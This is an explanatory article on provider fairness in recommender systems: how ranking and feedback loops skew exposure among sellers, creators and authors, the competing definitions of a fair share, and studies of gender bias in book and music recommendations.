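# Societal harms of recommender systems that ignore provider fairness: stereotypes, political polarisation and lost new businesses

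## What is provider fairness, and what harms are said to follow when it is ignored?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what that user will click, watch or buy. Streaming services use recommenders to pick the next song, online shops use them to fill the front page, and social networks use them to decide which post comes first. Each item is supplied by a provider, such as a musician, author, seller, news outlet or politician. Provider fairness is the requirement that a recommender divide users' attention among these providers by a defensible rule.

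Provider fairness is a concern because a recommender system tuned only to please its users can leave some providers with far less attention than their work or audience would justify. Researchers have warned of three consequences for society. Stereotypes may harden because users see a skewed sample of who writes, sings or leads. Politics may become narrower or more polarised. New businesses may fail because customers never come across them. Each warning depends on what "fair" means, which is not fully settled.

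### Three parties and a short list

Most recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, a family of methods that compare one user's clicks, ratings or purchases with those of other users. The software uses this comparison to score each item the user has not yet seen by its estimated relevance to them, then shows the five or ten items with the highest scores. The procedure does not consider the providers or how they fare.

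*Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (Burke, 2017) drew the distinction that later work uses between three groups with a stake in a recommendation: consumers, who receive it; providers, who supply or back the recommended item and gain when someone chooses it; and the platform, which runs the system and profits from a good match. Some systems raise questions of fairness only towards consumers. A bank that recommends its own credit cards has no outside providers to treat unfairly, but it can steer some customers to worse offers than others. Other systems raise questions of fairness only towards providers. Burke's example was Kiva, a site whose members fund interest-free loans to small entrepreneurs through local partners. Kiva made no personalised recommendations at the time, but if it did, it might want to spread the money fairly across those partners. Fairness towards members would not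 be at issue, because they are in effect donors. A rental site has to consider both sides, since it can disadvantage minority tenants and minority landlords at once.

Burke also noticed that a shopper who dislikes the results can search again or go elsewhere, while a provider has to wait until a suitable user turns up and the system happens to show that user the right item. He gave the example of Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, which might want new sellers to get "a reasonable share of recommendations" although they have had fewer shoppers than established sellers. Even if no law required this, Etsy would have a reason to do it because its business model depends on a varied market.

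It can be hard to say who the provider is. A song has a performer, several songwriters and a label; a news article has a journalist and a newspaper. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (Roy, Ding and colleagues, 2024) adds a further group, the people and organisations that take no part in the recommendation but are affected by it, including local businesses and political entities. Polarisation, if it happens, affects everyone in this group as well as the politicians whom the system passed over.

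Fairness to providers is difficult because list positions are scarce. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, a book-length survey, describe these positions as a rivalrous good, because putting one item first denies first place to every other item. A gain for one provider is therefore a loss for another, and someone has to decide which providers should lose out. Consumers mostly don't compete in this way, since one listener's excellent recommendations don't make another's worse. A platform can therefore often help badly served users without taking anything from the rest.

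### Measuring exposure

People look at the top of a list more than at the bottom, so a count of appearances is a poor guide to the attention a provider receives. Researchers therefore give each position a weight that falls as one moves down, and add up the weights. The exposure of a provider *p* is

$$E(p)=\sum_{u}\sum_{k} w(k)\cdot x_{p}(u,k), \qquad w(k)=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+k)}$$

where *u* runs over users, *k* runs over list positions, and $x_p(u,k)$ is 1 if the item at position *k* in user *u*'s list comes from provider *p*, and 0 if it does not. First place then counts 1, second place 0.63, third 0.50 and tenth 0.29. The logarithm is a convention, carried over from a standard measure of ranking accuracy. Ekstrand and colleagues leave the weight open, and a steeper one would make the gaps below wider.

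Suppose two providers, A and B, offer one item each, and the system estimates the relevance of A's item at 0.51 and of B's at 0.49 for each of a thousand users. Sorting by score puts A first every time, so A receives 1,000 units of exposure and B receives 631. Exposure is therefore split about 61 to 39, although the items' estimated merit is split 51 to 49.

The gap comes from sorting, which keeps the order of the scores but ignores how far apart they are. Scores of 0.90 and 0.10 would have produced the same 61 to 39 split. This happened without any prejudice, and even though the system judged every user's taste correctly and gave each user the best possible order. If the screen had room for only one item, B would have had no exposure. The gap also comes from just one round of recommendations, and a feedback loop may widen it if the system learns from the resulting clicks.

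The split is also easy to change, at least in theory, because the platform produces many lists and can vary the order from one user or visit to the next. If A came first in about 54 per cent of the lists and B in the rest, exposure would split 51 to 49. Ekstrand and colleagues argue that a single short list can rarely be fair to providers, and that fairness should be judged over a long run of lists. In some cases, such as a recruiter's list of job candidates, one might still want every list to be fair by itself.

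### Three rules for a fair share

Whether A's 61 per cent is too much depends on what share A should have had. The literature offers several answers, and three matter most here: equal shares, shares in proportion to merit (usually meaning estimated relevance), and shares that match users' past choices. If A's item drew 70 per cent of earlier clicks, the three rules give the following results for the same list.

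| Rule | A's fair share | Verdict on A's actual 61% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | about 11 points too much |
| In proportion to merit | 51% | about 10 points too much |
| Matching past choices | 70% | about 9 points too little |

So the platform is unfair to B under two of the rules and to A under the third, the past-choices rule. Reordering the items could not fix the unfairness to A, because A can get at most 61 per cent from a list that shows both items. The platform would have to leave B out of some lists.

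Each rule has a weakness that matters for the harms. Giving providers equal shares of exposure ignores whether anybody wants their items. Ekstrand and colleagues imagine a pianist on a job site where recruiters mostly want carpenters and electricians; showing the pianist's profile more often helps no one. Equal shares also treat a provider with one song like a provider with a thousand, unless the rule adjusts for catalogue size.

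The merit rule relies on the system's own estimate of merit. If the software underrates books by minority authors, exposure in proportion to that estimate carries the error over, yet the result still counts as fair under the rule. If an auditor compares a provider's total exposure with its total relevance, a system can also pass by showing the right amount of the provider's work to the wrong people.

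Matching recommendations to past choices is attractive because nobody needs to judge quality when users have already chosen. The rule can be applied to all users pooled together or to each user separately. In the second version, which the literature calls calibration, a listener whose history is 30 per cent women artists gets recommendations that are 30 per cent women artists. Both versions take past choices as the standard, including any influence earlier recommendations had on them. The consequence is severe for a new business, because a seller with no past customers has a fair share of zero, and a system that never recommends that seller satisfies the rule.

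The past-choices rule also underlies a common measure of unfairness between groups of providers. Gómez, Contreras and colleagues (2024), in *MOReGIn*, take a group's share of recommendations and subtract its share of past ratings:

$$\text{group unfairness} = \text{share of recommendations} - \text{share of past interactions}$$

Zero means that the group's share of recommendations equals its share of past interactions. If a group drew 40 per cent of past interactions and receives 30 per cent of recommendations, the result is −10 percentage points, and the group is under-recommended. For that group the measure could range from −40, if it received no recommendations, to +60, if it received all of them. This version counts appearances and ignores position, so it would not show the gap between A and B above, who appear equally often. A position-weighted version uses exposure instead of appearances.

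The choice of baseline can determine whether a group appears to get too few recommendations or too many. *MOReGIn* uses the group's share of past ratings. *Interplay between Upsampling and Regularization for Provider Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2020) uses its share of the catalogue, and *Managing multi-facet bias in collaborative filtering recommender systems* (2023) allows either. If the group in the example owns 25 per cent of the catalogue, its 30 per cent of recommendations is 10 points too low by the ratings baseline and 5 points too high by the catalogue baseline. Baselines can also differ widely in real data. In the film data that Gómez and colleagues used, North American productions drew 72 per cent of the ratings and European ones 23 per cent. A recommender that gave North American films 72 per cent of its places would show no disparity for North America by the ratings baseline,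 but equal shares among six continents would give those films only about 17 per cent.

*Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have no agreed definition of fairness and that mathematicians have proved some of the definitions incompatible. A recommender system therefore cannot satisfy them all, and somebody has to choose. Some authors choose without saying so. Roy and colleagues, for example, define provider fairness as treating all providers' items equally, which nearly adopts the first rule without arguing for it.

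### The harms as researchers state them

*CPFair* (Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo, 2022) gives all three warnings in a single sentence, which states that imbalances in the data could, if left unchecked, lead to "stereotypes, polarization of political opinions, and the loss of emerging business". The sentence is there to motivate the paper's method for re-ranking (changing the order of a finished list to meet a further goal), and it has no citation. The experiments use eight datasets, measure accuracy, novelty and exposure, and divide items only into popular and less popular ones. A less popular item may come from a newcomer, a woman or a minor party, or it may be a poor seller from a very large firm, so even the exposure results provide little information about the groups that the three warnings concern.

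Surveys of the field explain each claim in more detail. On stereotypes, Ekstrand and colleagues argue that users who see a skewed selection of providers may form a skewed idea of who creates things. If a recruitment site shows few candidates from racial minorities, its users may conclude that such candidates are rarer than they are. Their best-known example is about the people shown in items rather than the providers. Image searches for "CEO" return too many white men, which can affect what users believe about who runs companies and who could. This example also raises the problem of baselines again. Ekstrand and colleagues leave open whether the proportion of women in those images should match the proportion in the largest companies, all companies, or the general population.

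Claims about political harm are usually briefer and more tentative. Li and colleagues write that news recommenders may over-recommend some ideologies, "which may manipulate user's opinions". Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems*, write that a fair system brings users more varied and less common information, which "may help" to reduce polarisation. The first concern is that the system pushes many users towards one side, while the second is that it shows each user mostly familiar views. Evidence for one does not necessarily support the other, and a remedy for the first might worsen the second. For example, a feed that matches each reader's past choices would favour no ideology beyond what readers already chose, but some researchers suspect that this kind of calibration adds to polarisation when the items are news.

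The claim about lost new businesses has the most obvious mechanism. Li and colleagues describe online shops that favour popular sellers over other equally qualified sellers. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems*, say that Amazon tended to recommend larger merchants, so that smaller ones would struggle to compete even with better prices or quality. Ekstrand and colleagues link the problem to cold start, the difficulty of recommending items the system has little or no data on, and fear that established sources will crowd out new authors and artists. Wang and colleagues expect niche providers who get little exposure to leave the platform, which would then have less to offer its users.

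The list of harms has grown. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Amazon Music, group the harms of popularity bias by who suffers them. Creators, they say, lose streams and revenue, and because women artists are already under-represented, the bias reinforces an existing inequality. Some creators may also censor themselves to suit the algorithm. Platforms lose niche providers. In society, dominant norms drown out minority expression and, on some platforms, politics becomes polarised. Schirmer and colleagues call the harms to users, creators and platforms "measurable", but instead of measuring those harms, they measure how closely recommendations match a user's taste for popular or obscure items.

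### Two reviews that object

The sharpest criticism of these claims comes from inside the field. In *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 160 publications. Yashar Deldjoo also co-wrote *CPFair*. They found that most publications did not make clear what moral claim was at stake or who was making it. Researchers commonly assumed a target, such as a certain share of exposure for less popular items, and built an algorithm to meet it, but seldom discussed why that target was the right one. For many papers, Deldjoo and colleagues found no sign of a public debate outside computer science on whether it is fair to recommend niche films. Job recommendations were an exception, because discrimination there is the subject of real public debate.

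They object in particular to treating popularity bias as unfairness, since an item may be unpopular because it is bad. A measure that rewards a system for recommending less popular items, without checking their quality, also rewards it for recommending bad ones.

The methods used in the papers that Deldjoo and colleagues reviewed limit what they can show about whether the harms occur. Among 83 technical papers, six involved human participants, three reported field tests, and the rest replayed old data through new algorithms. Replaying old data can show how a list changes, but not whether a reader's opinions changed or a shop closed. It can also mislead about what users want. In one study of job recommendations that the review cites, an algorithm made the lists fairer with no loss of accuracy, but the participants preferred the original lists. More than a third of the papers used one of the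 MovieLens collections of film ratings, some of which hold no information on sensitive attributes such as gender. Only 16 works in the whole review looked at a system that changes over time, although several of the alleged harms, such as the slow disappearance of niche providers, can only happen over time.

Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, which reviewed 123 papers. Most of the papers assumed that a focus on popular items is a problem in itself, whatever the application. They write that claims about the harm "sometimes seem too general". For example, newspapers print bestseller lists, and few people consider it unfair that other books are left out.

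Klimashevskaia and colleagues also show that researchers use the term "popularity bias" for different things. Some mean recommending popular items more often than their popularity warrants, some mean any strong emphasis on popular items, and some mean the lopsided data from which the system learns. A song that gets 10 per cent of all plays and 10 per cent of all recommendations shows no bias under the first definition but may well show one under the second. Klimashevskaia and colleagues prefer to call it a bias when the focus on popular items limits the value of the system or harms someone involved. Under this definition, harm has to be demonstrated in each case. They think this is possible in some cases, such as when a music service mostly promotes artists who are already popular, which may reduce the chances of artists from an under-represented gender or genre.

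The objection that much of the literature assumes these harms is fair, though neither review shows that the harms are imaginary. The sentence in *CPFair* is a good example of this assumption, and the paper by Schirmer and colleagues suggests that the practice has continued despite the criticism.

### What a claim of harm has to establish

A claim that unfair recommendations damage society has three links, and each needs its own evidence.

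The first is unequal exposure. Someone has to show that the system gives a group of providers less attention than a stated rule would give them. An audit can do this by comparing the system's recommendations with the chosen baseline. As in the example of A and B, the audit measures the gap, but whether the gap is unjust depends on the rule. For instance, an audit may show that women musicians are under-recommended relative to equal shares but not relative to past listening.

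For the second link to hold, recommendations must change what users click on, buy, vote for or believe, or reduce what providers earn. A correlation is not enough to show this, because people who would have bought the bestseller anyway also see it recommended. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign different recommendations to users and track what those users do.

The last link is a change in society: more widely held stereotypes, a more divided electorate, or fewer new firms that survive. Adding up the effects in the second link is not enough to establish such a change. A reader who sees more one-sided news on one platform may read other news elsewhere. If a new shop loses customers because of a recommender, its owner is harmed, but the number of new businesses that survive may not change if those customers go to another new shop.

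## How does a small difference between providers become a large one?

In the example of A and B, ranking alone turned nearly equal scores into a 61 to 39 split of exposure. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) consider this a more fundamental problem than bad prediction, because better predictions would not remove it.

Real scores also contain errors, and real systems keep running after the first round. Both can make the gap larger.

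### A newcomer the system never shows

Suppose shoppers click on an established seller's product 10 per cent of the times they see it. A newcomer's product would draw clicks 12 per cent of the time, but hardly anyone has seen it yet, and the system estimates its rate at 8 per cent. The page has room for one of the two, and 10,000 shoppers arrive. A system that always picks the product with the higher estimate shows the established seller's product 10,000 times and collects about 1,000 clicks. In this severe form of cold start, the newcomer's product is never shown, so the system never collects the data that would correct its estimate.

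Suppose the platform reserves 500 of those showings for the newcomer. They bring about 60 clicks, the estimate rises to 12 per cent, and the system switches to the newcomer. The other 9,500 showings bring about 1,140 clicks, for a total of 1,200 instead of 1,000. If the newcomer's true rate had been 8 per cent, the test would have brought about 40 clicks instead of the established seller's 50, a loss of about 10 clicks in 1,000. The possible gain is twenty times the possible loss, so the test is worthwhile for the platform even if only about one newcomer in twenty is this good. However, in roughly one test in ten, a newcomer with a true rate of 12 per cent would get 50 clicks or fewer by chance, and the system would go back to the established seller.

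Engineers call this kind of test exploration. Testing a hundred newcomers would take 50,000 showings. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing site with over half a billion users, where testing every new item fully would be impractical. Pinterest first picks out the new items that look most promising, so some newcomers still never get a test.

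Pinterest's ranking models underrated new items more often than they overrated them, although a lack of data could cause errors in either direction. Gudmundsson and colleagues explain that the models relied heavily on how often users had clicked on or saved an item before, so they under-predicted interest in new items and over-predicted interest in old ones. New items were also at a disadvantage because some of the numerical descriptions of items came from the boards on which users had saved them, and a new item is on few boards or none. When a description was missing, filling the gap with a simple default value could lower the item's score further.

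Pinterest's remedies include a bonus that shrinks as an item gets shown:

$$\text{bonus}=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\beta n}}$$

where *n* is the number of showings so far, α sets the size of the bonus and β sets how fast it fades. Take α as 3 percentage points and β as 0.01 (these numbers are only for illustration). The newcomer's 8 per cent becomes 11, which beats the established seller's 10, since a seller with a long record has almost no bonus. If clicks keep arriving at 8 per cent, the bonus drops to 2 points after 125 showings and the newcomer loses the place, at a cost of two or three clicks rather than ten. If they arrive at 12 per cent, the newcomer soon needs no bonus. The drawback is that a good newcomer can more easily fail a shorter test by chance.

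### When clicks become the next training data

A feedback loop can create a gap between two providers even if the system initially treats them equally. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, use a model in which each user sees one creator at a time and follows that creator only if they are better than everyone the user already follows. All users agree on who is better. The recommender picks creators in proportion to their number of followers plus one. With two creators and no followers, each has an even chance of being picked. Once one user follows one of them, that creator's chance rises to two in three.

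Jaoua and colleagues call an outcome fair to, say, the third-best creator if that creator ends up at least third in followers. In 20,000 runs of their model, the outcome was fair to the creator who fared worst by this measure only 57 per cent of the time. A recommender that picked creators at random did hardly better, at 58 per cent, because the order in which users see creators matters. Users follow the second-best creator only if they haven't already seen the best one, so two creators can be shown equally often and get very different results. When the platform began by showing every possible pair of creators, in both orders, to equal groups of users, each creator got a fair outcome in at least 80 per cent of runs. In a test on real film ratings, the method helped less when the data already contained more bias.

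*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence of this kind of loop on a real platform. During a week in 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get people to go to bed by adding a small bonus, between 1 and 5 a.m., to the scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It chose at random which users' feeds would have the bonus, and switched the bonus off for each user after one reminder. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use went up by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and use remained higher for weeks. Their explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and so had little data showing that they liked it. The reminders supplied that data, and later feeds included more celebrity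 content.

Because the platform assigned users at random, the rise in use is credible. The explanation is less certain, since Luo and colleagues infer it from how the feeds changed. Only about one user in six got a reminder because of the bonus. If the whole effect came through these users, their use must have risen by about 13 per cent of the average, which is a lot for one short video. The experiment shows that a recommender can overlook demand, but it did not test this for unknown providers, since the people in the videos had between 100,000 and more than 10 million followers each.

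### Twenty rounds of film recommendations

Most research on feedback loops relies on simulation, because few academics can experiment on a live platform. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started with MovieLens 1M, which contains about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. In each round they trained a recommender on the ratings, produced a list for every user, and simulated the user picking a film from it, with films near the top more likely to be picked. They then made up a plausible rating for that film and added it to the data for the next round. They ran 20 rounds with three algorithms. UserKNN recommends what similar users liked, BPR learns to rank the films a user has rated above the ones they haven't, and MostPopular recommends the most popular films each user has not yet seen.

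With all three algorithms, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round. The share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's list shrank, most clearly with BPR, which had started with a fairly wide selection. The recorded tastes of men and women also converged, and those of women, who had supplied only a quarter of the ratings, changed more.

Mansoury and colleagues also explain the drift with a formula. If the data holds *D* ratings, each round adds *K* more, and the recommended films are on average θ more popular than the films in the data, then the average popularity in the data rises each round by

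$$\frac{K\,\theta}{D+K}$$

The next round of recommendations starts from this higher average. The argument assumes that θ is positive, meaning the recommender already favours popular films, so it shows how a bias persists and grows but not where it comes from. Under the formula, a round that adds about 6,000 ratings to a million existing ones moves the average by only 0.6 per cent of θ. On a young platform with 10,000 ratings, the same additions would move it by about 38 per cent of θ. Early rounds therefore have the largest effect, which fits the finding by Jaoua and colleagues that their method works best before much bias has built up.

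Newer simulations mostly show the same trend. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, ran eight algorithms on four datasets from films, music and online shopping. Dietmar Jannach also co-wrote the two reviews that criticised the field for assuming harm. The simulated users picked at random from a list of 30 items, so items gained nothing from being near the top. Recommendations still became more concentrated over time, except with a neural network on the smallest dataset. A list that leaves out most of the catalogue is therefore enough to cause the loop, even if users don't prefer the first item.

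The size of the effect varies between markets. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated two years of Amazon purchases and of listening on the music site Last.fm, and varied how often users followed recommendations. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items take everything. With one algorithm, the coefficient on the Amazon data was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. On Last.fm the changes were small, and one simple algorithm sent new listeners to obscure artists. In both cases the growth in concentration slowed over time, so the simulated markets levelled off rather than ending with a single winner.

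### Providers who leave

De Pasquale and colleagues give an example in which providers, unlike those discussed so far, can leave the platform. The platform has three groups of users and three creators, and shows each user one creator. The numbers under each creator are the value a user gets from seeing that creator.

| User group | Users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
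| Group 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the example, the platform knows every user's taste and shows each user their favourite creator. Groups 1 and 2 see Creator 1, Group 3 sees Creator 2, and every user gets a value of 0.9. But this gives Creator 1 about 95 per cent of the exposure, Creator 2 about 5 per cent and Creator 3 none. Creators are likely to leave if they get less than 10 per cent, so Creator 2's chance of staying is about half a per cent, and Creator 3's is even lower. Once both have left, Group 3 can see only Creator 1, and its value per user falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

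De Pasquale and colleagues then add a rule that gives every creator a minimum share of exposure. A minimum of 12 per cent would give Creators 2 and 3 each an 88 per cent chance of staying. The platform would have to show Creator 2 to some of Group 2, who like that creator moderately, and Creator 3 to people who get nothing from it. Total value across the 210 users would fall from 189 to about 159, and three quarters of that loss would come from promoting Creator 3.

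Their alternative is a minimum-opportunity rule, which sets each creator's minimum in proportion to how much users value that creator. If the minimum is just high enough to give Creator 2 the same 12 per cent, Creator 3 gets almost nothing and leaves. Total value is then about 181.

De Pasquale and colleagues rightly stress how much better off Group 3 is in the long run. But if the platform does nothing and both creators leave, total value is 182 per round, about the same as under the opportunity rule and well above the total under the exposure floor. In this example, then, the opportunity rule mostly moves value from Group 2 to Group 3 rather than increasing the total, though one may well think that is fair. The rule also requires an estimate of how much users value each creator. A newcomer whose value the system underrates would be treated like Creator 3 and get little protection.

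One departure can also set off a chain of others. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (2024) models a market in which users leave when they can't find what they want and creators leave when too few people watch them. A system that always gives users their current favourites doesn't account for the risk of losing creators.

Providers may also stay but produce less. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024), some of whose authors work at Meta, models creators who decide how much to post. In the model, the more precisely the system matches users to their favourite creators, the less the creators post in total. If two creators split an audience evenly, one of them can raise their share from 50 to about 52.4 per cent by posting 10 per cent more. A creator who already has 95 per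 cent of the audience would gain less than half a percentage point by doing the same, and so would the rival. The paper cites field experiments in which extra exposure led creators to make more videos.

### Providers who adapt

The providers who remain have a reason to make whatever the system rewards. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) considers a platform that recommends only content above a minimum quality. Able creators put in just enough effort to reach the minimum, while less able ones give up. A platform could therefore raise the quality of what it shows and still lose providers.

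Creators also act on guesses about the algorithm, which may be wrong. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (Shim and Jhaver, 2026) cites earlier interviews and surveys in which some creators believed that recommenders favour provocative posts and adjusted their work accordingly. Some left abusive comments up under their posts because they thought the extra activity would help. These choices can make content more alike, or nastier, whether or not the algorithm rewards them.

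Exploration that helps the newcomer with the 12 per cent click rate might also discourage niche work. In the model of *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022), more exploration leads creators towards content with broad appeal, because the system shows their work to a wider mix of people. Yao and colleagues find that exploration increases how much creators produce. The two results are compatible, since a platform can have more content and less variety.

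### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a result. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compares good simulations to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which one simple preference about neighbours was enough to divide a city. The model was useful even though it left out nearly everything about real cities. Similarly, the three-creator example shows that a platform can drive out a valued creator without bad data or prejudice. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations are deliberately simpler than real systems.

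How often this happens depends on the numbers assumed. If creators in the example left when their exposure fell below 3 per cent instead of 10, Creator 2 would have about an 85 per cent chance of staying without any rule. A real threshold would depend on the provider's costs and on whether they have other ways to reach customers. Assumptions about users matter just as much, as the range from 0.71 to 0.95 in the Amazon simulation shows.

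Small choices in measurement can reverse a conclusion. Winecoff and colleagues tried to reproduce a simulation which had found that recommenders make users' behaviour more alike than an ideal system would. The original simulation paired users by the system's estimate of their taste, while Winecoff and colleagues paired them by their true taste, a difference of one line among hundreds of lines of code. In their version, two of the algorithms made users less alike than the ideal system did.

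The simulations by Mansoury, Holzleitner, Barlacchi and their colleagues have two gaps that matter especially for claims about new businesses. They all use a fixed catalogue, so no newcomers enter, and they can't be used to distinguish deserved popularity from undeserved popularity. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a loop that makes a good item more popular can be a benefit, but it is hard to know whether quality or the system made the item popular. Live tests could help, but they are harder to run on providers than on users, because providers take longer to react and a platform can't easily split them into separate groups without cutting each group off from part of its audience.

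### Neglect and favouritism

In the cases above, providers lost exposure through neglect. The system was designed to please users, and nobody had decided to hold back the newcomer or Creator 2. Platforms also favour some providers on purpose. Luo and colleagues note that platforms routinely raise the scores of influencer partnerships and sponsored videos. A shop that sells its own goods alongside other sellers' goods has an obvious motive to do the same.

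Neglect and favouritism can look identical from outside, because an audit of exposure shows only that one seller gets more than another. Telling them apart requires looking at the scores. Under neglect, the system ranks by its unaltered estimate of what users want, and the remedy is better data or a rule about exposure. Under favouritism, someone has added something to that estimate, and the remedy may be to remove it. Such additions aren't always wrong. Pinterest, for example, deliberately adds a bonus to the scores of new items to undo neglect.

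Favouritism can also start a feedback loop. A paid or strategic boost produces clicks, which enter the training data, so the recommender may keep favouring that provider after the boost ends. Similarly, the feeds in China kept showing celebrities after the sleep campaign was over.

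## Do recommenders under-recommend women and artists from smaller countries?

A recommender that learns from past clicks can neglect a whole group of providers as easily as a single newcomer. Researchers have tested this for women who write or make music, and for musicians from countries that supply little of a platform's catalogue. In most of these tests, women's share of recommendations was close to their share of users' past choices, though sometimes a few percentage points lower. In simulations, local music's share fell much more, but only with some algorithms. The main experiments, from 2019 to 2024, tested the standard algorithms of the time on public records from book and music sites, so their results may not apply to the services people use in 2026.

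### Books by women

In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand and Kluver (2019) first measured women's share of books and of reader activity. Where library records gave the author's gender, women had written 22.7 per cent of the books in the Library of Congress, a rough measure of what publishers produce. Women had written 30.6 per cent of the books rated on Amazon, and their books received 38.9 per cent of the ratings. On GoodReads, a social network for readers, women had written 37.7 per cent of the books, and their books made up 48.2 per cent of additions to members' shelves. Readers on these sites therefore chose books by women more often than the supply would suggest.

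These figures leave out many books. The library records gave the author's gender for only about half of the Library of Congress books, 35 per cent of those on GoodReads and 29 per cent of those on Amazon. Ekstrand and Kluver chose not to guess the other authors' genders from names or photographs, and they don't know whether the missing books are disproportionately by one gender. The records also had no category for non-binary authors.

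They sampled 1,000 users from each site, and from a smaller one called BookCrossing, who had each rated or shelved at least five books by authors of known gender. They then produced 50 recommendations per user with several algorithms. The table gives women's average share when the algorithms learned only from which books a user had picked and ignored star ratings.

| | Amazon | BookCrossing | GoodReads |
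|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own records | 39.4% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| Similar users | 40.1% | 39.3% | 42.2% |
| Similar books | 36.5% | 45.4% | 49.1% |
| ALS (learns hidden traits of users and books) | 39.8% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| BPR (learns to rank picked books above others) | 38.3% | 42.5% | 44.6% |
| Most popular books for everyone | 48.6% | 39.0% | 42.4% |

Only the popularity list on Amazon moved the average by more than five points, and that was towards women. Recommending similar books moved the average about three points away from women on Amazon, but more than four points towards them on each of the other sites.

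Using star ratings gave worse results for women. On GoodReads, the similar-users method with star ratings lowered women's share from 45.3 to 36.4 per cent. But its accuracy score was also more than a thousand times lower than that of the same method without them.

Averages can hide what happens to individual readers, so Ekstrand and Kluver also estimated how closely each user's recommendations followed that user's record. If *p* is women's share of a user's record and *r* their share of the recommendations, the model, leaving out random variation, is

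$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}=b+s\cdot\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An algorithm with *s* = 1 and *b* = 0 reproduces each reader's share of women exactly. With *s* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, a reader whose record is 80 per cent by women gets recommendations that are 67 per cent by women, while a reader at 20 per cent gets 33 per cent. Most algorithms had an *s* above 0.5 when they ignored star ratings, so their recommendations reflected much of each reader's leaning. When they used star ratings, *s* was small and *b* was negative, so a reader with an evenly balanced record was recommended more men than women.

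Ekstrand and Kluver then forced the lists to contain roughly equal numbers of books by men and women. Their better method repeatedly took the highest-ranked book that did not make the imbalance worse. They measured accuracy by how high the list placed a book that the user had picked but the system had not seen. Without star ratings, the method reduced accuracy by between 1.7 and 8.0 per cent. Matching each reader's own balance of men and women instead reduced it by at most 4.2 per cent. With star ratings, the largest loss was 23 per cent, for the same poor recommender on GoodReads.

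Gender balance therefore required only a fairly small loss of accuracy, but Ekstrand and Kluver do not call it the right target. They write that they lack the data to judge whether women are under- or over-represented, or what the "true" shares would be.

### Two answers from the same music data

In music, women make up a smaller share of artists than men to begin with. Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, used two public datasets from Last.fm, a site that logs what its members play. They classed a band by the gender of most of its members. Men made up about 82 per cent of the artists they could classify. For about four in five listeners, more than 80 per cent of the artists they played were men.

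Like Gómez and colleagues, Shakespeare and colleagues subtracted a group's share of past choices from its share of recommendations. They then divided the result by the share of past choices to get what they call bias disparity. If women's share falls from 20 to 16 per cent, the disparity is −0.20 for women but only +0.05 for men, whose share rises from 80 to 84 per cent. Every algorithm that Shakespeare and colleagues tested raised men's share and lowered women's. A list of the most popular artists had the largest effect, and the two more sophisticated personalised methods had the smallest.

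Shakespeare and colleagues then reversed the gender imbalance by keeping only listeners whose artists were more than 60 per cent women. Here the recommenders favoured women more than the listeners did. The researchers conclude that these algorithms can amplify existing biases in the data, and they found no evidence that the algorithms create new ones. The reversed data covered only 100 listeners from one dataset and 400 from the other. The personalised algorithms also chose five artists from ten that the listener had already played, so the results show which familiar artists they favour but provide little evidence about how they recommend new ones.

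*Break the Loop* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021) used the same two collections and got a different result. In the larger one, women made up 25.3 per cent of what people had listened to and 25.4 per cent of the artists that ALS recommended. Their share of recommended tracks was 29.0 per cent, slightly more than their share of listening.

The two teams made different choices that could explain this. Ferraro and colleagues kept only solo artists. This excludes many of the most popular men, because the most-played male acts in the data that Shakespeare and colleagues used were mostly bands. The teams also used different algorithms. Neither team tested which difference mattered, so it is unclear whether standard music recommenders reduce women's share of listening.

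Ferraro and colleagues found a large gap between the positions of the first man and the first woman in the list. On average, the first man was 0.6 places below the top and the first woman 6.8 places below it, so a typical listener would see a man in first or second place and the first woman in about eighth.

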